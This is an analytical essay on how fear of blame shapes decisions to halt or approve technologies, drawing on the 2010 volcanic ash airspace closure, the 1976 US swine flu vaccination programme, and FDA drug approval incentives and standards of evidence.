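On 14 April 2010 an eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent fine ash towards Europe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, advised aircraft at the time to avoid ash at any concentration. Its guidance drew on incidents such as one in 1982, when a British Airways 747 lost power in all four engines after flying into ash over Indonesia. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) acknowledged in a May 2010 briefing that no hard scientific evidence supported the zero limit. The limit had caused little trouble while aircraft could fly round the ash, but this cloud covered some of the busiest airspace in the world.

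On 15 April the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, announced that it would stop clearing flights to enter the contaminated airspace. Airliners need clearance to enter controlled airspace, so NATS closed it by withholding permission. The closure was the default by the no-decision test, but a drastic act by the status quo and normality tests, because those aircraft would have flown on an ordinary day.

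Reopening, by contrast, took five days of negotiation. The CAA held conference calls with almost 100 organisations and sent up aircraft to measure the ash, but the engine manufacturers wanted more data before agreeing that any amount was safe. They agreed on the afternoon of 20 April. The CAA's board met 45 minutes later and approved a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, and UK airspace reopened at 10 pm. Aircraft could fly normally below 0.2 milligrams and with extra inspections between 0.2 and 2 milligrams. Nine manufacturers publicly supported the limit, and their support would have given the CAA some protection if an aircraft had crashed after the reopening.

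The closure affected 10 million travellers, and estimated losses ranged from €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion. British Airways' chief executive, Willie Walsh, called the ban a "gross over-reaction to a very minor risk", as Nathan Skinner reported in a risk management magazine. The CAA's chief executive replied, in CAPA's *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive*, that the regulator had to establish what was safe before it could reopen airspace.

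Following the rule did not protect the regulators from blame. *Risk, interest groups and the definition of crisis* (Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock, 2013) studied the episode using internal CAA documents and interviews with officials and airline staff. According to a summary of the findings in Breaking Travel News, *New study reveals economic pressures during 2010 ash cloud*, media reports overlooked the international rules that bound the regulators, and the absence of a crash left the CAA open to blame for excessive caution. Before the eruption, airlines had not responded when regulators asked to discuss changing the standards.

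The public may have blamed the regulators because closing the airspace looked like an action, or simply because millions of stranded passengers made the harm from a possible false alarm obvious. We can't distinguish these explanations using this episode, but it does show that officials can be blamed for a halt that existing rules require.

IMechE's *Volcanic ash*, a report from Britain's mechanical engineers, says that regulators later changed the rule, with limits of up to 4 milligrams. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in 2011, airlines could fly through medium or high concentrations of ash if they had first made a case that it was safe, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation*. The airline pilots' federation, IFALPA, was less comfortable with the first relaxation, to 2 milligrams. Its *Operations in the presence of volcanic contamination*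 says that European ministers accepted that limit under economic pressure, when no clear threshold for danger existed.

A year after the eruption, *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011) reported laboratory tests of whether the ash could have harmed aircraft. The particles were harder than cockpit windows and stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. They would have melted at temperatures well below those inside a jet engine. Gislason and colleagues concluded that the concerns about air transport were "well grounded".

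The tests show that this was a dangerous kind of ash, but not that there was enough of it over Europe to bring down an aircraft. The early sample came from the ground about 55 km from the crater, and the cloud thinned as it travelled. Other evidence is mixed. FlightGlobal reported apparently severe engine damage to Finnish air force jets that had flown on 15 April, while the CAA's test flights over the following days found only low levels of ash.

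The CAA had received no reports of engine damage by mid-May, but that does not prove that airliners could have flown safely throughout the closure. Gislason and colleagues report that ash production fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after 18 April, and that the volcano had stopped producing the finest ash by about the day the airspace reopened.

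## What voters and legislatures punish

Most people who can halt a technology, such as air traffic managers, are not elected. But they answer to politicians, who can dismiss them or call them to hearings, and politicians answer to voters. To guess how much blame an error would bring, an official has to consider what both groups punish.

### Blame before credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributes this to a "negativity bias" in voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a policy helps a thousand people and harms another thousand by the same amount, those it harmed are more likely to remember it on election day.

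Weaver lists several ways politicians can avoid blame. They can keep an awkward question off the agenda, pass the decision to somebody else, find a scapegoat, or "jump on the bandwagon" by joining the popular side. The political scientist Christopher Hood adds tactics such as sticking to a written procedure and doing what everyone else does. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) credit him with dividing the participants into "blame makers" and "blame takers".

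An official worried about a reactor could postpone the safety review, refer the question to a minister, or wait for another country to shut down the same design. The reactor would keep running in the meantime. The same tactics would keep a new drug off the market, because they all leave the current situation in place.

A false alarm takes a useful product away from people, and a miss injures them. Both are losses, so we can't tell from negativity bias alone which error officials should fear more. The theory does predict that officials will get less credit for a correct halt than blame for an equal harm, even when the public can see that the halt worked.

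Politicians may overestimate the risk that voters will punish them. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger 2014) cites findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, a standard example of an unpopular policy. But governments may make such cuts only when they have found a way to avoid the blame, in which case the risk was real and they managed it successfully.

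Trying to avoid blame can also backfire. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves report experiments in which people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of leaders who deflected it. Accepting responsibility may help appointed officials less, because a minister might welcome the admission but still dismiss them.

### Relief and prevention at the ballot box

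Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward prevention. They matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time so that counties that always vote Republican or often flood would not distort the findings, and they also allowed for national swings.

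Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error allows for a reward at most about 15% as large as the one for relief.

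Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The $7 figure is an average, and the next project would probably do less good than those the government chose first. It is also imprecise, since their standard error implies a range from about $1.60 to $13, but even the bottom of that range is above the cost. The government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

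The reason voters ignored preparedness is less clear. Credit going to successors does not fully explain it, because projects that a president started and finished within one term earned no more votes than others. Large projects did no better than small ones. Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not communal relief spending such as clearing debris.

Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so voters may have overlooked the spending because they could not see the damage it prevented, or because almost none of it was paid to them directly. This uncertainty limits what the study can tell us about halts, but a halt has both disadvantages, since it protects people from something they never see and pays them nothing.

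A recent disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The later survey counted only first choices, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't explain all of it. An official who wants public support for a halt may have to act soon after an accident.

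Voters also punish damage itself, at least in some cases. Healy and Malhotra (2010) found in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* that the president's party lost votes where tornadoes had caused economic damage. Presidents therefore have an indirect reason to limit damage, even if voters don't reward them for precautions. That reason may be weak, because in the 2009 study the effect of damage on votes was too small to distinguish from zero.

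### The decision to vaccinate a country

Election results provide little evidence of what happens to individual officials. The US swine flu programme of 1976 is a more direct example. Although it was a vaccination campaign rather than a halt, the officials who ran it took a drastic precaution against a danger that never came.

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused hospital treatment, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in his case and three others. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, but investigators found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

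The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 review by Neustadt and Fineberg, commissioned by the next health secretary, Joseph Califano. A CDC employee told them that staff had foreseen a "no-win situation". If a pandemic came, millions of people would be angry that they could not get vaccinated when they wanted, and if it didn't, critics would accuse the agency of crying wolf.

Most members of the CDC's advisory committee privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures when they met on 10 March. One member, Russell Alexander, raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until there was more evidence. CDC staff had already rejected this because air travel could spread the virus faster than clinics could vaccinate people. A colleague also warned the CDC's director, David Sencer, that if people died, critics would say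 "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

Sencer recommended vaccinating everyone, arguing in his memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". David Mathews, the health secretary, thought this settled the matter politically, because nobody could tell voters after a pandemic that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to act on. One participant in the White House discussions called the memo "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if President Gerald Ford refused.

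Ford first asked a group of scientists whether they had any objections. None spoke up, and on 24 March he announced the programme with the creators of the two polio vaccines, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, beside him. The budget official who had pressed for the meeting thought the scientists should commit themselves publicly, which would also have spread any blame. But Ford did not try very hard to avoid blame himself, since he made the announcement even though Mathews had offered to do it for him.

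Fear of being blamed for missing a real threat therefore pushed these officials to act. A written warning, a deadline and the comparison with a famous catastrophe would have made inaction hard to defend.

A rough calculation suggests that the decision was not absurd. Neustadt and Fineberg note that some experts may have had two separate risks in mind, perhaps a 2% chance that the virus would spread and a 2% chance that it would be as severe as in 1918. The chance of both was then 1 in 2,500. Mathews told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans, so the expected toll was 400 deaths. Guillain-Barré syndrome killed 32 of the roughly 40 million people vaccinated, which suggests about 170 deaths if the whole country had been vaccinated. Even at those odds, vaccinating everyone could have saved lives on average if the vaccine prevented most flu deaths. However, Mathews's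 estimate did not account for antibiotics, which doctors did not have in 1918.

Storing the vaccine might have been better still, and this is Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks, before they lost their supply of eggs for growing the virus. The decision to start injecting people could have waited, perhaps for a second outbreak, but Sencer had presented production and injection as a single decision. Nobody had decided what evidence would make them change the plan. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so he continued the program.

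By summer, insurers were refusing to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and Congress was reluctant to give the companies special protection. Legislators were then alarmed by newspaper reports in early August of deaths among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was a suspected cause for four days. The CDC ruled it out on 5 August, and a House committee promptly shelved the bill to protect the manufacturers. Ford complained publicly, and both chambers passed the bill within a week. The chairman of the House Rules Committee reportedly told a sceptical colleague, "Don't tell me anything about it, I don't want to know," and House members voted without having copies of the bill.

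### Stopping the vaccinations

The first clinics opened on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine, and the halts lasted only a few days. By 14 October, all nine states had announced that they would resume or said that they soon would.

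A more serious warning came in late November, when a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. The state's immunisation officer, Denton Peterson, telephoned the CDC, where a doctor showed no interest in a single case. Within a week Peterson had three more cases, and Alabama reported another three. The CDC then surveyed neurologists in 11 states. The results suggested that vaccination raised the risk of the syndrome, but they did not convince all the CDC's advisers.

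Sencer recommended a suspension on 16 December, and Ford agreed the same day. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then. Doctors had found only one new human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

Weak evidence was enough to justify the suspension because, without an epidemic, stopping the vaccine would have done little harm even if it were safe. Stopping it during an epidemic would have required stronger evidence. By January, CDC figures showed a risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome of about 1 in 105,000 for vaccinated people, roughly eleven times the risk for others. Sencer and Millar (2006) argue in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that protection against a circulating virus would have outweighed this small risk.

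Stopping promptly did little for the officials' reputations. The press critics whom Neustadt and Fineberg quote objected to the programme, not to its suspension. Five days after the suspension, the *New York Times* published an article headed "Swine Flu Fiasco". Critics took the halt as confirmation that the officials should never have started the programme.

Lifting the halt was easier to defend. The vaccine against another flu strain, Victoria, was available only in doses that also contained the swine flu vaccine, so the suspension had blocked both. In January 1977 the CDC's advisers recommended releasing these doses for elderly and chronically ill people. The assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, agreed but left the decision to the new administration, which would take office three days later. Then Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. Califano held an advisory meeting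 in front of reporters and television cameras and followed the advisers' recommendation to release the vaccine. He told the press, "Everything I heard, you heard". The *Washington Post* praised the decision and the openness.

### Who took the blame

Califano's deputy told Sencer three days before that meeting that the department would replace him. The news leaked while Sencer was in the room, and many people assumed that Califano had dismissed him on the spot to distance himself from the programme. Neustadt and Fineberg report that Sencer was replaced because he had run the CDC for more than ten years and swine flu had made him less effective. A new party had also just taken power, and Cooper lost his post too. The programme probably contributed to Sencer's dismissal, but he might have been replaced anyway.

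His successes did not protect him, even though the programme vaccinated twice as many people as any previous flu campaign and the monitoring system he had expanded helped link the vaccine to a rare side effect within weeks. Sencer and Millar call that system the programme's "Trojan horse". An official who looks harder for harm is more likely to find some and take the blame for it.

Voters seem to have cared less. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, swine flu was not much of an issue in the 1976 election, which Ford lost, and the penalties they describe came from the press and the incoming administration. They also expected the CDC to have more trouble persuading people of the next danger. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. If so, a false alarm can harm the public later by making people less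 likely to believe a genuine warning.

The disaster-spending data show that prevention wins few votes when it works, and the swine flu case shows that a precaution against a danger that never arrives can damage the career of whoever proposed it. These risks do not always stop officials from acting. In 1976 they expected criticism whatever they did, and still preferred to risk a needless programme than to risk deaths they could have prevented. Nearly thirty years later Sencer still thought they had been right, and wrote with Millar that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction". He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the decision had also damaged his career.

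Critics of drug regulation draw a different lesson. Henry Miller, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official whom *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes, treats the vaccine as a mistaken approval. He argues that Congress and the media punish such mistakes so severely that regulators try to avoid them whatever the consequences. The case only partly supports him, because Sencer and Cooper were the vaccine's leading advocates and neither ran the FDA bureau that licensed it.

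## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

Miller's complaint is one version of an argument that economists have made about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the 1970s. FDA reviewers raise a false alarm when they refuse or delay a drug whose benefits outweigh its risks, and they commit a miss when they approve one that is ineffective or too dangerous. The argument is that reviewers fear misses much more than false alarms, and that patients die waiting for drugs that would have helped them.

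### Victims nobody can identify

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates the incentive with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If Tommy dies from the side effects of a new drug, doctors can trace his death to the drug, reporters interview his parents, and the officials who approved it share the blame. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents will probably never learn that the drug existed. Reviewers therefore expect blame for deaths caused by drugs they approve but not for deaths caused by delay, and they demand more evidence than is good for patients. This excessive caution also tends to last, because a harmful drug on the market injures people until somebody withdraws it, but a good drug that nobody can buy produces no evidence of what it would have done.

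Miller gives an example from the early 1980s, when he led the FDA team reviewing human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but would not sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Because the supervisor had no doubts about the drug, this is unusually clear evidence of blame avoidance. The refusal caused little delay, since the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the company applied.

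Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, chiefly in Europe. The FDA had never approved it. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training programme for FDA officials in the early 1980s, they asked why the officials would not base decisions on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. They also knew that an official could be honoured for correctly refusing a drug. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who had held up thalidomide, after births in other countries had shown the harm she prevented.

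### What the 1962 law cost

Wardell and Lasagna point out in *Regulation and Drug Development* that thalidomide also led Congress to pass the 1962 drug amendments unanimously, although the new requirements would not have prevented a similar tragedy. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over trials on people.

The amendments also reversed the default. Under the previous law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. After 1962, a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, so a reviewer could keep a drug off the market by doing nothing.

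The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the 1962 change in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Grabowski gives the figures in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*. The FDA approved an average of 56 new chemical compounds a year from 1950 to 1961 and 17 a year after 1962. Peltzman estimated demand for new drugs before and after the change, and used the difference to value what patients had lost. He put the lost benefits of the missing drugs at $300–400 million a year and the cost of higher prices, due to weaker competition, at $50 million. Patients saved under $100 million by wasting less money on ineffective drugs, which left a net loss of $250–350 million a year, or about 6% of all drug spending.

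Most of this loss depends on how many drugs the amendments kept off the market. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, Peltzman concluded that the amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by about 60%. But the FDA's count, which Grabowski reproduces, shows that approvals fell from 76 in 1959 to 30 in 1962, and Congress did not pass the amendments until late that year. The agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that scientists had temporarily exhausted the existing ideas for new drugs. He noted that approvals had also fallen in England, France and Germany, and that drugs offering a modest or important advance had kept reaching the US market at a fairly steady rate.

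Schmidt's explanation is probably incomplete. In a foreword to Grabowski's book, the economist Yale Brozen calculates that between 1961 and 1973 introductions of new compounds fell by 28% worldwide but by 53% in the United States. Regulation may well explain much of that gap, though not the whole fall since the 1950s.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins objected that Peltzman's calculation assumed doctors start out too enthusiastic about a new drug, when some may be too cautious at first. In a doctoral thesis, James Jondrow found that the amendments' benefits exceeded their costs, but he left out the value of drugs that never reached patients. Grabowski thought Peltzman's conclusion would hold under other ways of valuing drugs if Peltzman was right that the amendments had caused the decline and that most earlier drugs worked.

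Estimates in lives are even less certain. The pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that 1,200 Americans would have lived if a safer type of sleeping pill had reached the US when it reached Britain, five years earlier. *Quotations*, a collection of economists' comments on the FDA, cites Dale Gieringer, who estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He thought that the FDA's extra caution, compared with foreign regulators, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. These figures favour faster approval, but the highest estimate of deaths from delay is nearly six times the lowest, and the casualties were not all deaths.

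The FDA replied that patients were missing very little. In 1974 Schmidt told the Senate that 590 drugs sold in five other countries were unavailable in the United States. Most duplicated drugs that Americans already had, and he named only one breakthrough, a treatment for a bone disease. He conceded that some others were more convenient or had a better balance of benefits and risks. Wardell's sleeping pill is an example of a drug that can save lives without being a breakthrough.

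Peltzman's study measured the cost of a stricter burden of proof, which is not evidence that reviewers feared blame.

### Commissioner Schmidt's remark

The usual evidence that FDA staff fear blame for approving drugs is a remark Schmidt made in 1974. Writers who quote it trace it to his speech "The FDA Today: Critics, Congress, and Consumerism", given at the National Press Club in Washington on 29 October. Schmidt said that the FDA could not find one case in its history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a new drug. He added that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count, and that the conclusion for staff was obvious.

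Less than three months earlier, Schmidt had faced such a hearing himself, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). Eleven current and former FDA employees had testified under subpoena. According to a summary by the chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, they said that the agency questioned their judgment only when they recommended refusing a drug, and that it had moved all of them out of their areas of expertise. Schmidt answered that approvals and refusals went through the same process. His head of drugs, Richard Crout, said it was "completely stupid" to suppose that managers wanted "another thalidomide weighing on our consciences". He also said that a refusal letter was harder to write than an approval, because it had to list the drug's deficiencies and the company could challenge it legally.

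The hearing partly supports Schmidt's remark, since the senators were investigating whether the FDA was too lenient. But it also gives a reason to treat the remark with care, because Schmidt had just heard his own staff describe pressure to approve drugs, and he had an interest in telling the public that the pressure was against approval.

Congress had also paid some attention to delay. Kennedy opened the hearing by mentioning critics who thought that the FDA's "go slow policies" were depriving Americans of treatments, and the agency had answered another Senate subcommittee's questions about foreign drugs in 1973. Schmidt's claim is more plausible if he meant that no committee had investigated the refusal of a particular drug.

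The FDA has faced pressure at congressional hearings to make drugs available. The Cato Institute describes 1979 congressional hearings on the "drug lag", the delay in new drugs reaching Americans, after which the FDA created a fast track for important medicines. *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* (Brennan, 2016) reported that the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, urged the FDA at a 2016 Senate hearing to approve a specific drug. The FDA approved it that September over the objections of its own reviewers.

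Congress still investigates approvals too. PharmTech's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under Scrutiny* describes a congressional report on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved even though the evidence that it worked was questionable and parts of the agency opposed approval.

### Known risks and uncertain ones

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the FDA's second mistake is to prefer a well-known risk to an uncertain one, even when the uncertain risk is smaller on average. In an experiment, 91 American state judges imagined running a drug company that could sell one of two dyes used in body scans. The old dye killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new dye was one in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it could be as high as one in 50,000. Over three million scans, the old dye would be expected to kill 30 patients and the new one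 20. Yet 57% of the judges chose the old dye, mostly because they expected it to bring less legal liability.

The judges were guessing how courts would treat a company, so the result doesn't directly measure how regulators think. But regulators have a similar reason to prefer the old dye. Nobody learns anything new from a death caused by a known risk, but a death from the new dye makes it look more dangerous than its approvers had said.

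Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty should count in a drug's favour when doctors can learn from using it. Suppose a patient needs treatment twice. The old treatment works half the time. For the new treatment, any success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, so its chance of working the first time is also one half. If it works, its estimated success rate rises to two-thirds, and the patient should use it again. If it fails, the estimate falls to one-third, and the patient should switch to the old treatment. Starting with the new treatment gives an expected 0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 1/2) = 1.08 successes, compared with 1 for using the old treatment twice.

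The advantage comes entirely from being able to switch. Patients would not have that chance if a drug caused irreversible harm years later. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also acknowledge that agencies hesitate to withdraw drugs because doing so means admitting a mistake.

### Choosing the standard of evidence

By convention, the FDA counts a drug as passing a trial only if an ineffective drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) replace this fixed limit with one that minimises the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and refusing effective ones. They estimate the harm of refusing an effective drug from data on the death and disability each disease causes, and weigh it against the harm from an ineffective drug's side effects.

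A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and let z be the benefit measured in the trial divided by its standard error. On average z is 0 for a useless drug and, in a trial of typical size, 2.8 for one that works. As in the earlier formula, F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A result of z is e^(2.8z − 3.92) times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and approval does less expected harm when this ratio is greater than M/F. Rearranging gives the rule:

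approve if z > 1.4 + ln(M/F) / 2.8

| Relative cost of the errors | Best limit for useless drugs passing | Working drugs refused |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm is 10 times as bad | 28% | 1% |
| Both are equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| A miss is 4.8 times as bad | 2.5% | 20% |
| A miss is 10 times as bad | 1.3% | 28% |

In this example, the conventional 2.5% limit is right only if approving a useless drug is nearly five times as bad as refusing a good one. For a deadly disease with no treatment, refusing a good drug is more likely to be the worse error. If 50 of 100 drugs for such a disease work, the 2.5% limit refuses about 10 good drugs and approves about one useless one. The 28% limit refuses fewer than one good drug but approves about 14 useless ones. If refusing a good drug does 10 units of harm and approving a useless one does 1, the total harm is about 101 units under the 2.5% limit and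 about 21 under the 28% limit.

Using real disease data, Isakov and colleagues got results close to the two ends of this table. The best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional limit was too lax for that disease.

These limits depend on assumptions that a regulator might reject. If only one new drug in ten worked, the 28% in the example would fall to about 9%. A very lenient limit might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, making that lower success rate more likely. Still, the prostate cancer result counts against the idea that fear makes the FDA too strict for every disease. If its standard is too strict for one disease and too lax for another, it seems more likely that the FDA is applying one rule to both.

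### Patients, reputation and deadlines

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the FDA's caution to concern for its reputation. He argues that the agency's influence over companies, doctors and courts depends on its reputation for protecting patients, and that a dangerous approval could damage that reputation for years. Waiting for more evidence protects it as long as nobody important objects to the delay. When patients object, the same concern should make officials work faster.

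Carpenter tested this in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), using 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were quicker when newspapers covered the disease more, and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. Wealthy charities may concentrate on diseases for which the drugs are easier to judge, so the correlation doesn't prove that lobbying sped up the reviews. But it fits the reputation theory better than the view that officials never suffer consequences for delay.

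AIDS activists showed the public who was being harmed by delay. On 11 October 1988 they held a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA", and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. The protest was not the only reason the FDA moved faster, because the agency had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987 after a review of less than four months. The Cato Institute's *Failed FDA Reform* concludes that patients can get quicker decisions only by forming vocal interest groups. People with a rare or undiagnosed disease may be unable to form such groups.

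In 1992 Congress passed a law that charged drug companies fees to pay for more FDA reviewers and set goals for finishing reviews, which let all companies see when the agency was late. The goals are now about 10 months for standard drugs and 6 for important ones, called priority drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median time to approval fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 to about 6 for priority drugs. The share of new American drugs that the US approved before any other country rose from 28% before the law to 50% after a further reform in 1997. By 2012, researchers could no longer find a clear average lag behind other countries.

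The deadlines may have made some approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label (1.2 to 20.5).

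The Pink Sheet's *Drug Review* reported that the FDA denied that deadline pressure was linked to safety problems. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the intervals are wide and the effect could be much smaller. Reviewers may also take longest over drugs that already look risky, which would put more of those drugs near the deadline even if nobody rushed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reports that the proportion of approved drugs that companies later withdrew did not rise in the 1990s. There could still be a deadline effect, because fewer problems among other approvals could offset those among last-minute ones.

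Other evidence also suggests that faster reviews can lead to more harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite research by Mary Olson on 381 drugs approved from 1990 to 2004, which linked longer reviews to fewer harmful reactions. If reviewers had just spent longer on riskier drugs, she should have found that longer reviews were linked to more reactions.

Some reviewers also reported pressure from their superiors. After the 1997 reform, the campaign group Public Citizen collected comments from FDA medical officers. One officer had recommended rejecting two drugs in two years, and the agency had approved both without consulting that officer. Public Citizen concluded that Congress, companies and senior FDA staff were pushing for approvals. The comments resemble the testimony from 1974, though in both cases the people who felt overruled had the most reason to speak.

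### Speed and pressure in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has long faced political pressure to approve drugs quickly. Under the first President Bush, according to BioWorld, the Democratic congressman Ted Weiss accused the White House of pressing the FDA to speed up approvals despite the agency's "serious misgivings". A similar dispute arose in 2025 over the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a programme meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. On an FDA podcast, *Who Buys the Spin — Hook, Line and Sinker?*, officials called faster decisions "the holy grail of drug regulation".

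In April 2026 the office of Rep. Auchincloss, a Democrat, published statements from current and former FDA staff, one of whom complained of "an appalling focus on 'media wins'" (Office of Rep. Auchincloss, 2026). Auchincloss alleged that the vouchers favoured companies with ties to President Trump's movement, and his office reported in May that he considered the programme illegal because Congress had never authorised it. An FDA spokesperson replied that the agency's power to give some applications priority was well settled. The staff statements are anonymous and were published by a political opponent, so they show that some employees felt pressure, but not how many did or whether the pressure changed any decision.

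George Tidmarsh, a senior FDA official, resigned in late 2025, a few months after joining the agency, while officials were investigating accusations connected with a lawsuit against him. He believed the investigation began because he had questioned whether the faster programme was legal, according to a news report reposted by Bloomington Drug. The FDA said it had put him on leave because of "serious concerns" reported to a court and the inspector general.

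Other critics say the FDA is still too strict. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lighter regulation, argues in *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) that the agency is far too rigid and turns companies down for using historical data, relying on studies from a single region or having minor manufacturing problems. This argument draws on only five case studies. The group also found in 2023 that when the agency and its scientific advisers disagree about a drug, the agency is far more likely to refuse it than approve it. Both sets of critics could be right if the FDA is hurrying some favoured drugs through while holding the rest to a strict standard.

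The FDA has also made its refusals easier to find. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, in July 2025 the agency published more than 200 letters telling companies why it had rejected their drugs. Those letters concerned drugs it later approved, but it then released another 89, including letters about drugs still off the market. The Pink Sheet's *Complete Response Letters* mentions one company, Saol, that cannot afford the new trial the FDA wants for its treatment of a very rare disease. Patients with that disease can now see why the drug is unavailable.

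Rapaport (2015) reported on a study that compared the FDA's refusal letters with companies' press releases. Many companies announced nothing or left out most of the FDA's reasons, and they rarely mentioned findings that linked a drug to more deaths. Leaver's model assumes that a company will publicise a wrongly tough decision, but a drug company may prefer silence if the publicity would also alarm investors. Publishing the letters could therefore expose more wrongful refusals and show the public that others were justified.

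### Refusal as the default

Despite the pressure for speed, drug reviewers are likely to refuse approval too often. If a reviewer does nothing, the drug stays off the market and patients keep the treatments they already have. Refusal therefore counts as an omission under both the no-decision test and the status quo test, and anyone who judges harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions will lean towards refusal. Fear of blame usually pushes the same way, because patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than patients harmed by the lack of a refused one.

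The burden of proof is a third pressure against approval. Schmidt told senators in 1975 that the FDA had once worked like "the policeman on the beat", taking companies to court after it found a dangerous product, but that later laws had shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers (U.S. Senate, *Congressional Oversight of Administrative Agencies*, 1975). Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the company. Wardell and Lasagna point out that no test can prove a drug completely safe, so a nervous reviewer can always find a respectable reason to ask for another study.

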